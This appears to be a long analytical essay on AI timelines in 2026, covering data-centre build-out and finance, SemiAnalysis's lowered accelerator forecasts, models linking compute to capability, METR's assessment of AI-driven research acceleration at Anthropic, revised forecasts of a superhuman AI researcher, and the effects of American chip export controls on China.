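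Estimates of how many projects are late vary widely. SemiAnalysis disputed a claim, circulated during the year, that half of the American data centres due in 2026 were behind schedule. Over six months, its forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by under 5% for those that developers build and rent out. SemiAnalysis sells this data, but it has also reported delays, including one at an Oracle site in New Mexico. It already assumes that developers' schedules are too optimistic, so a project can be late without changing its forecasts.

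Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the world would add about 50 GW in 2027, roughly as much as it had built in total up to 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed about 25 GW. But the SemiAnalysis team counted over 24 GW due in 2027 at just 40 of several hundred advanced sites, and most of those 40 were more than half finished. The team also counted almost $1 trillion of binding leases signed during 2026. Gerstner's guess looks too low unless a large share of these projects slip into 2028.

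Plans for 2028 were much less settled than those for 2027. 金融界's *SemiAnalysis深度：11月选举如何影响算力增量？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a SemiAnalysis report from just before the American midterm elections, gives 33.8 GW of planned data-centre capacity for the 20 leading states in 2027, with about three-quarters already under construction. For 2028 the figure was 62.2 GW, and 70% of it was in 13 states that were about to vote. Texas had nearly 30% of the national total, or about 18 GW. The largest unknown there was when the state's environmental regulator would resume issuing permits. After the elections, Cleanview counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause on data centres. Those states hold 41% of planned American capacity.

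Finance tightened at the same time, most of all for "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. Mint reports that the head of one, Nebius, described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed", and that bonds issued in September by another, CoreWeave, were trading at 67 cents on the dollar. Large companies could still borrow. Microsoft sold $25 billion of debt even though it had cash left over after spending $45 billion on capital projects in the September quarter. Amazon and Meta had not cut their 2026 spending plans, according to Energy News Beat's *The AI Boom Didn't Run Out of Demand*.

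### SemiAnalysis's November cut

On 13 November, 11 days after its previous update, SemiAnalysis sharply lowered its forecast of spending on AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models (456X Semi-AI, *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, 2026; EconoTimes, *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*, 2026).

| Year | New spending forecast | Change from previous forecast | Growth on the year before |
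|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | Almost none | – |
| 2027 | $627 billion | −19% | 60% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | −28% | 21% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | −41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | −40% | 16% |

SemiAnalysis gave three reasons and put more weight on the first two. Leading AI companies had added revenue more slowly in the third quarter. Lenders and shareholders had become more cautious, especially about projects without a large cloud company as a customer. The elections had delayed 5.8 GW of American capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, with further regulatory delays reducing capacity in 2028.

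For AI timelines, the number of chips matters more than the money paid for them, and the forecast for chips fell much less than the forecast for spending. SemiAnalysis cut its 2030 forecast for silicon area, the total area of the processors in these chips, by only 15%, a delay of about four months at the growth rate forecast for 2029. In dollars, the delay is over two years, because the new forecast doesn't reach until 2030 a level that the old one reached before 2028.

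Most of the difference comes from lower prices. SemiAnalysis expects cheaper memory and smaller profit margins at Nvidia. EconoTimes reports that SemiAnalysis also lowered its revenue forecast for the chips from Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, but did not change the number of chips it expects. If tight finance reduces demand for memory, it will probably also ease the memory shortage, so the two constraints partly offset each other. The forecast for electricity use in 2030 fell by about a third, but 60% of that reduction came from expecting future chips to draw less power than planned.

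The analyst Daniel Newman doubts that SemiAnalysis's reasons justify such a large revision. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*, he notes that ten days earlier the firm had identified over 9 GW of new capacity behind SpaceX's expansion plans. He regards plans for 2027 and most of 2028 as largely fixed. The timing of the cuts partly supports him, since they are smallest for the years in which construction is already under way and largest for the years in which investors can still change their minds.

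### Sold-out capacity and lower forecasts

While AI spending forecasts fell, companies renting out compute reported more customers than they could serve. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, quotes CoreWeave's chief executive as saying the company was largely sold out through 2027. Its prices for older Nvidia chips had risen 30–50% in a quarter. Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chips and renewing expired contracts at prices 20% higher. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's Record Q3 Results Can't Silence Wall Street* reports record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and a forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter.

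These reports describe current and near-term demand for compute, while the lower forecasts concern what investors will pay for later, so both can be right. A lack of finance could even keep compute sold out and expensive, because fewer competitors could afford to build. High rental prices are therefore weak evidence that the build-out will continue at its current pace.

Anthropic's spending commitments depend on revenue it does not have yet. The company had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. It has committed to pay $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute, and expects to incur about half of that cost by the end of 2030. That averages over $100 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations generated $6.57 billion in cash, and its investors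 and lenders supplied $110.74 billion (Waters, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). If revenue grows more slowly than investors and lenders expect, the shortfall will appear in orders for 2028 and later, well after the slowdown.

In late November there were signs that compute might be getting less scarce. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a newsletter very hostile to the AI boom, cites a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut the rent on Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips by as much as 35%. One seller's discount could reflect weaker demand or large new capacity at that company. In early December, the research firm DIGITIMES still saw demand well above supply. 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026) reports the firm's forecast that accelerator shipments will grow by 64.6% in 2027, to 26 million, even though new American export rules had led it to lower its estimate for Nvidia.

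### Why investors build in steps

The planner in the GATE model would invest $25 trillion at once because it knows the returns in advance. Real investors have to find them out. Suppose $1 trillion of data centres has a 40% chance of earning $2.5 trillion and a 60% chance of earning nothing. Building everything at once breaks even on average. If investors can instead build a tenth, see whether it earns money, and build the rest only if it does, they have a 40% chance of gaining $1.5 trillion and a 60% chance of losing $100 billion. That is an average gain of $540 billion, before counting the cost of the delay.

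Investment in AI infrastructure can take years to pay off. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) forecast almost $4 trillion of capital spending and just under $2 trillion of AI revenue by 2030, with annual revenue overtaking spending around 2032. According to Epoch AI, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024.

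Epoch AI combines this caution with the lengthening delays in the table above. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. In 2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and its stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but with the longer delays Epoch AI puts the date around 2035.

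A simplified version of the calculation shows how an extra year of delay per tenfold increase can add up to five years. At 2.2-fold growth a year, the stock takes 1.4 years to triple and 5.6 years to triple four times, an 81-fold increase. Each tripling adds about half a year to the delay. If investors wait for the results of one round before paying for the next, the four rounds take 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 years longer than before, a total of 5 extra years. Two tenfold rounds would cover a slightly larger range and add only 3 years, but investors would risk far more money each time.

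The result depends heavily on the added delay, which Epoch AI knows only roughly. At four months per tenfold increase, which it also considers plausible, the extra 5 years in the example would shrink to less than 2. Companies can also work faster than usual. Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while similar projects typically take one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and investors might learn to judge a model's commercial value before its release.

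The events of 2026 support the argument only in part. Companies signed almost $1 trillion of binding leases in a year, so they were clearly not waiting for the results of each round before committing to the next. But one quarter of slower revenue growth helped lower a forecast for 2030, as one would expect if investors watch returns and adjust.

A slower build-out also may not slow the largest training runs immediately. Epoch AI thought companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their compute for training. If a company starts with 10% of its compute in training and its total compute grows 2.2-fold a year, fivefold growth raises that share to 23% after one year and 52% after two. Experiments would by then have lost almost half of their share, which could already be slowing algorithmic progress. In the third year, fivefold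 growth would require more compute than the company has.

### From slower compute to a later date

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much such a slowdown would delay capabilities. Their result, that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute, follows from three assumptions.

They first assume that an AI's time horizon depends only on effective compute. Write g for a growth rate, so that doubling in half the time means twice the g, and label the time horizon Y, training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. Then

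g_Y = ε × (g_C + g_A),

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

They also assume that algorithmic progress follows Jones's equation with experiment compute as the only input, so g_A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Because compute has been growing so fast, they expect this adjustment to take only months. Finally, they assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, so both grow at the same rate g. Substituting these into the first equation gives

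g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Time horizons and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate from 2019 to 2025. If λ/β is fixed, ε must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons can change only if g changes, and halving g halves that rate.

Whitfill and colleagues use values of about 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β in their appendix. With these values and ten times the compute, the larger training run alone multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. Better algorithms from ten times the experiment compute multiply it by another 2.7, for a total of 7.7. Almost half of the predicted effect therefore depends on the assumption about algorithms.

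#### The test on Llama and Qwen

The comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models tests whether ε is constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the models' time horizons from their scores on other tests. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

A single slope explained 91% of the variation across the 30 data points, but the line flattened for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same amount of data, so the larger models had less data for their size. The ratio of data to model size has probably stayed closer to constant in the models behind METR's trend. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. A curve with diminishing returns explained 97%, although a more flexible curve will nearly always fit better. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider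 evidence from two families of models decisive.

#### The forecast

The estimate of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as *The Information* reported them in September 2025, and assumes that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–30 rate. It also assumes that the amount of computing a dollar buys will keep improving at its 2018–2025 pace.

The resulting slowdown from about 2028 delays the point at which AI can do one-month tasks at a 50% success rate by four years, from 2029 to 2033. The delay is longer for an 80% success rate, at seven years, because that milestone was further away when the slowdown began. For example, if growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away takes three years, a delay of two, while one that was three years away takes nine, a delay of six.

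#### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Whitfill and colleagues leave out any software loop that runs without more chips, and claim accuracy only until such a loop begins. To see how much this matters, suppose again that compute growth falls to a third of its old rate, but algorithms keep improving as fast as before. With λ/β at 0.95, time horizons then grow at 66% of their old rate instead of 33%. The two-year delay shrinks to six months, and the six-year delay to about a year and a half. If AI labour made algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast as before, there would be no delay.

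The spending path is another weak point, because companies' plans change quickly. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* compares an old forecast of $125 billion for AI compute in 2027 with its current model of $720 billion for accelerators alone. Suppose compute doubles every six months, then slows to doubling every 18 months. If OpenAI raises its plans and ends up with twice the compute it projected in 2025, milestones after the slowdown arrive 18 months sooner, compared with only six months sooner for those before it. If growth also stays fast for longer than the 2025 plans implied, the forecast moves even closer to 2029.

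Falling chip prices would have a similar effect. In SemiAnalysis's November forecast, spending grows by 21% in 2028 and 5% in 2029, a slowdown similar to the one in OpenAI's projections. Silicon area grows by 80% and 57% in the same years, so each dollar buys about 50% more silicon each year, before any improvement in what a given area of silicon can do. If prices fall this fast, a forecast that converts dollars into FLOP at the historical rate overstates the slowdown in compute.

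Diminishing returns would make the delay longer. When Whitfill and colleagues used the curve that flattens for large models, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. With that curve, each gain in the time horizon needs a larger increase in compute than the last, so more of the remaining growth has to happen after the slowdown. The five-year difference depends largely on how they interpret a few of the biggest models in two families.

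## Evidence from inside AI companies

How long a compute slowdown would delay AI depends on whether AI labour can keep algorithms improving while chips are scarce. If it can, AI companies should see the effect first, because they use their best models for research before releasing them. The most detailed outside look at this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

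### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, records of code output, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though it was allowed to use Anthropic's models for free.

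METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some members of the team disagreed.

The main measurement behind this is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

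The choice of method makes the estimate more uncertain than that interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading.

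The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

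METR gives several reasons it could be wrong. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical usefulness improved.

### What the redactions hide

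Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR could say that its conclusions relied on redacted evidence, but not what that evidence was. It acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

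Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. This may be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders with an estimate of the total acceleration and without the data needed to work out how labour, compute and algorithms combined to produce it.

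An earlier case shows how much a company's public summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR judged that the public document understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

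### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Readers can't follow the whole argument because of the redactions, but the published part relies largely on ruling out other explanations.

Research gets harder as the easy gains run out, so a large acceleration means that some input must have grown unusually fast. METR looked at Anthropic's figures and is confident that training compute, the obvious candidate, did not start growing faster. Larger training runs still contributed to progress, but if training compute grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, it can't explain why progress sped up.

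This leaves AI labour as a likely cause. METR found that interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

The elimination is incomplete because METR's confident statement covers training compute but not experiment compute. If Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, algorithms could have improved faster without any help from AI. METR may have ruled this out using evidence it cannot publish.

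The percentage is also hard to interpret, because the shares attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Suppose AI labour makes progress 1.6 times as fast, more experiment compute makes it 1.2 times as fast, and the two effects multiply, giving 1.92. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so 78% of the acceleration would disappear. Without the extra compute, the pace would be 1.6, so 35% would disappear. These shares add up to 113% because each driver increases the other's effect. So even if METR's 80% is right, other causes could be responsible for more than the remaining 20%.

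METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is compatible with the chip and finance shortages described above, which would mostly reduce the compute available from 2028. The best-funded AI companies can also get chips when smaller ones can't. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident that its current view is right.

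### From faster engineers to faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't raise the company's by the same amount.

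#### Measuring the individual gain

Measuring how much faster someone works with AI is hard, even in careful experiments. METR was comparing how long software developers took on tasks with and without AI. In February 2026 it reported that a growing number of developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the data probably left out the people who benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but had only very weak evidence of how much more.

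A survey doesn't require people to give up AI, but it relies on their own estimates. In its May 2026 survey of AI usage, METR asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced, which can differ a lot. Suppose someone uses AI to make ten charts in the time that one used to take. They are working ten times as fast, but if they only needed two of the charts, the value of their work has at most doubled. METR calls surveys flawed but useful, and says the most serious problem is that people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately.

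Anthropic's earlier staff survey had more basic problems. When METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, it criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

Code output provides a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa worked out what this would mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine in the standard way that economists call Cobb–Douglas, their total output rises by a factor of

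8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Every model Kwa tried gave a factor above 2, but he had to assume that AI-written code is as good and as concise as the older code. If half of the new code were padding, the increase would be fourfold instead of eightfold, and total output would only double. Kwa stresses that the conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree.

#### Why most of the gain disappears

If a company's engineers become more productive, its research speeds up less than proportionally, because experiments also need chips. Faster research then speeds up only part of AI progress, because some progress comes from larger training runs.

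Ryan Greenblatt estimated in 2026 that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

A simple calculation gives similar results. Give labour a weight of one-third in research, as in the earlier estimate of the software loop, and assume that algorithms and training compute each used to contribute half of AI progress. If compute keeps growing as before, then

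pace of algorithmic progress = (labour productivity)^(1/3),

overall pace = ½ + ½ × pace of algorithmic progress.

| Gain in labour productivity | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

By this calculation, staff who are 12 times as productive would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, so the polls and METR's estimate could both be right despite looking very different. But the result depends heavily on labour's weight. Progress would be 2.2 times as fast with a weight of one-half, and 1.3 times as fast with one-fifth. Estimating the weight would require the kind of data that companies don't publish.

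The table also shows only the immediate effect, which wears off as further improvements get harder to find. Progress will stay faster only if AI keeps getting more useful to researchers.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, months before METR's assessment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on the AECI. That trend was rising by about 13.6 points a year, so the model was roughly five months ahead of it. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to AI, but gave no details.

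Some people found this hard to reconcile with a survey in which Anthropic employees reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. It also asked the company to give its own view of the speed-up, or to say so if it didn't take the survey seriously.

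However, the two claims are about different periods. Mythos Preview could not have done much to speed up its own development because it did not exist for most of that time. If it made staff four times as productive, the effect would appear in later models. The jump must have come from earlier AI models, human ideas, more compute or luck.

More compute is a plausible explanation. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as Anthropic's previous top model, which suggests that it was much larger. If Anthropic's index, like Epoch AI's, rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, a training run 2.4 times as large as the trend implied would account for all 5.8 points. Anthropic would then have reached a higher score early because it brought forward its spending on compute, and later models should have fallen back towards the old trend.

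The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the old trend. This is weak evidence for some readers' conclusion that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research. Opus 4.7 came out soon after Mythos Preview and was less capable, so it is a poor measure of how fast the company's best models were improving.

METR's assessment, which covers several later models, makes luck or a single unusually large training run less likely to be the main explanation. It is consistent with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, since METR also thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025.

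The two sides were also, to some extent, answering different questions. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and rarely by contributing on its own. Suppose a researcher has an idea that would take six months to test, and AI agents help test it in two. Anthropic could reasonably credit the researcher with the improvement, but without AI it would have come four months later. A timeline depends on the four months saved. To estimate them, Anthropic would have to judge how long the work would have taken without AI, which it can't determine from a list of who had which idea.

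### A test of the AI Futures Model

METR's estimate gave forecasters a rare chance to test a model of interacting drivers against new data. Five days after METR's assessment appeared, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's model, last updated in August, had failed that test badly.

They first converted METR's figures into an AI-attributable acceleration, the part of the speed-up that comes from using AI in research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, the result is

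1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

Even in the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, the probability of an acceleration of 1.7-fold or more by November 2026 had been less than 4%. An acceleration of that size is more surprising than it may seem, because with the weights in the table above, it would take about a 14-fold gain in staff productivity.

#### Filtering the simulations

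To get new forecast dates, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its parameter ranges but used only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. If they had run 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7 by November.

Their main milestone this time was a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. In the filtered simulations, the median date was February 2027, three months away.

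Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, that AI had made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, which moved the dates later. In most simulations that reached 1.7 in November, the acceleration had grown faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 since May, so the second condition removed some of the steepest paths.

They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
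|---|---|
| Simulations that match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in productivity gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

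Every member of the team expected the milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Most of these methods use information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their productivity, or its index exaggerates recent progress, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

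#### What went wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and mistakes in the model's structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns AI coding ability just below the level of the Automated Coder, the main milestone in their earlier forecasts. At that stage, the model has to estimate how much partial automation speeds up research, and a mistake there would affect everything that follows.

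Filtering cannot correct such a mistake. The simulations that passed the filter reached 1.7 because their parameters happened to be unusual, and in the median simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with Anthropic staff telling METR that AI mainly assists people. If AI achieved the same acceleration in another way, for example by greatly reducing the effort engineering takes, there might be less room for further gains once chips became the limit, and the filtered dates would be too early.

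It may also be that the model was roughly right and METR's estimate is too high. Filtering for 1.7 treats that figure as known, but METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that 0.3 increase, the acceleration due to AI would be only 1.24.

How far the forecast should move depends on how strong METR's evidence is. Suppose the acceleration can only be 1.7 or 1.2, with probabilities of 4% and 96% under the model. If METR's findings are 10 times as likely under 1.7 as under 1.2, the probability of 1.7 rises to 29%. If they are 50 times as likely, it rises to 68%. Someone who trusted the old model would therefore need very strong evidence before adopting the filtered dates in full. Someone who already thought the model was badly flawed, as the August team partly did when it adjusted the results by hand, has less reason to keep the 4%.

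Other forecasters were also surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz himself was not very surprised and changed his views only slightly.

### The industry-wide trend

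Progress across the industry looks steadier than Anthropic's. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster around April 2024. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so the doubling it reports is in addition to that earlier acceleration. The industry's frontier shows no comparable second acceleration. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

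One reason for the difference is that Epoch AI mostly tests models after their release, while METR could include models that Anthropic had only just finished training. If those models are as good as METR's data indicate, the industry trend should steepen once Anthropic and its competitors release models that good.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with the frontier. Suppose its best model was 10 points behind in October 2025, and both had been rising by 15 points a year. If Anthropic caught up over the next year while the frontier kept rising at the same rate, its score would have risen by 25 points, or 1.7 times as fast as before. After that, it could keep up that pace only by making the frontier itself rise faster.

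Epoch AI's explanation for the 2024 acceleration also shows that progress can speed up sharply without AI doing the research. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of Epoch AI's four measures. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning and other models, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. But several other curves fitted almost as well, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate or rule out a continuing acceleration.

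Revenue, another outside measure, can mislead in a similar way. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would have grown faster as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company sped up.

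### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI, rather than more compute, is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

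In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks this acceleration is already happening. She adds that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had crossed its early-warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted version.

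Whether progress has doubled by the policy's definition depends partly on the baseline. METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, which it suspects may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If the company sustained a faster pace earlier, the ratio under the policy's definition would be lower than 2.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood relative to the policy. If that analysis included yearly figures for experiment compute, staff, AI labour and gains in algorithms, outsiders could begin to estimate how the inputs combine. Those figures would also show much of what drives the speed-up, which is the information Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

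## Decisions by companies and governments

A company that thinks its research is speeding up dangerously can slow it down, and a government can try to slow down other people's research. To measure how much such a decision changed the date of an AI milestone, we would have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe the alternative, so every estimate relies on a stand-in, such as progress at a rival company or in the years before the decision.

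### American chip export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The first rules covered only chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia therefore designed a chip for China, the H800, that calculates about as fast as its H100 but exchanges data at less than half the speed. The government banned the H800 a year later. In 2025 it blocked a weaker chip, the H20, allowed it again within months, and in December agreed to sales of the more powerful H200.

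Chinese companies also got around the controls by stockpiling chips before each new rule and renting others abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

#### Compute and efficiency

Export controls can't be the only reason training compute has grown more slowly in China than elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that training compute for the largest Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold in the rest of the world. The slower Chinese growth began about a year before the first controls. American companies also had far more money to spend, so their training compute would probably have grown faster even without controls.

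DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a model developed with scarce compute. According to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, not counting earlier experiments. Meta had used about 31 million hours on H100s for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's engineers had the chips calculate while data was still in transit, and limited how many machines each piece of text could pass through. These techniques are especially useful when chips exchange data slowly, so the export controls probably influenced what the engineers worked on.

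It is less clear that chip scarcity sped up algorithmic progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 roughly fit the existing trend of falling costs and matched American models seven to ten months older. Amodei favours strict export controls, so he has a stake in this reading. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was getting advanced chips, not money.

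#### Domestic chips

The United States gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei by blocking Nvidia's chips, but it made Huawei's chips harder to produce by blocking chip-making equipment. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The *Financial Times* reported two months later that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

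Growth in China's domestic chip production may still be the most lasting effect of the export controls. Once Chinese companies have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips and expanded their own factories, lifting the controls would not restore the old market for American chips. This would be lock-in caused by American officials' decisions rather than by an accident of early adoption.

#### The gap between leading models

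If the controls slowed China, its best models should have fallen further behind. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, progress is proportional to the growth of compute. Compute that grows threefold a year doubles 68% as often as compute that grows fivefold, so over three years Chinese models would fall about 11 months further behind.

The American lead over Chinese models has not visibly widened. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. He gave no data for this, and his range is too wide to show a change of a few months.

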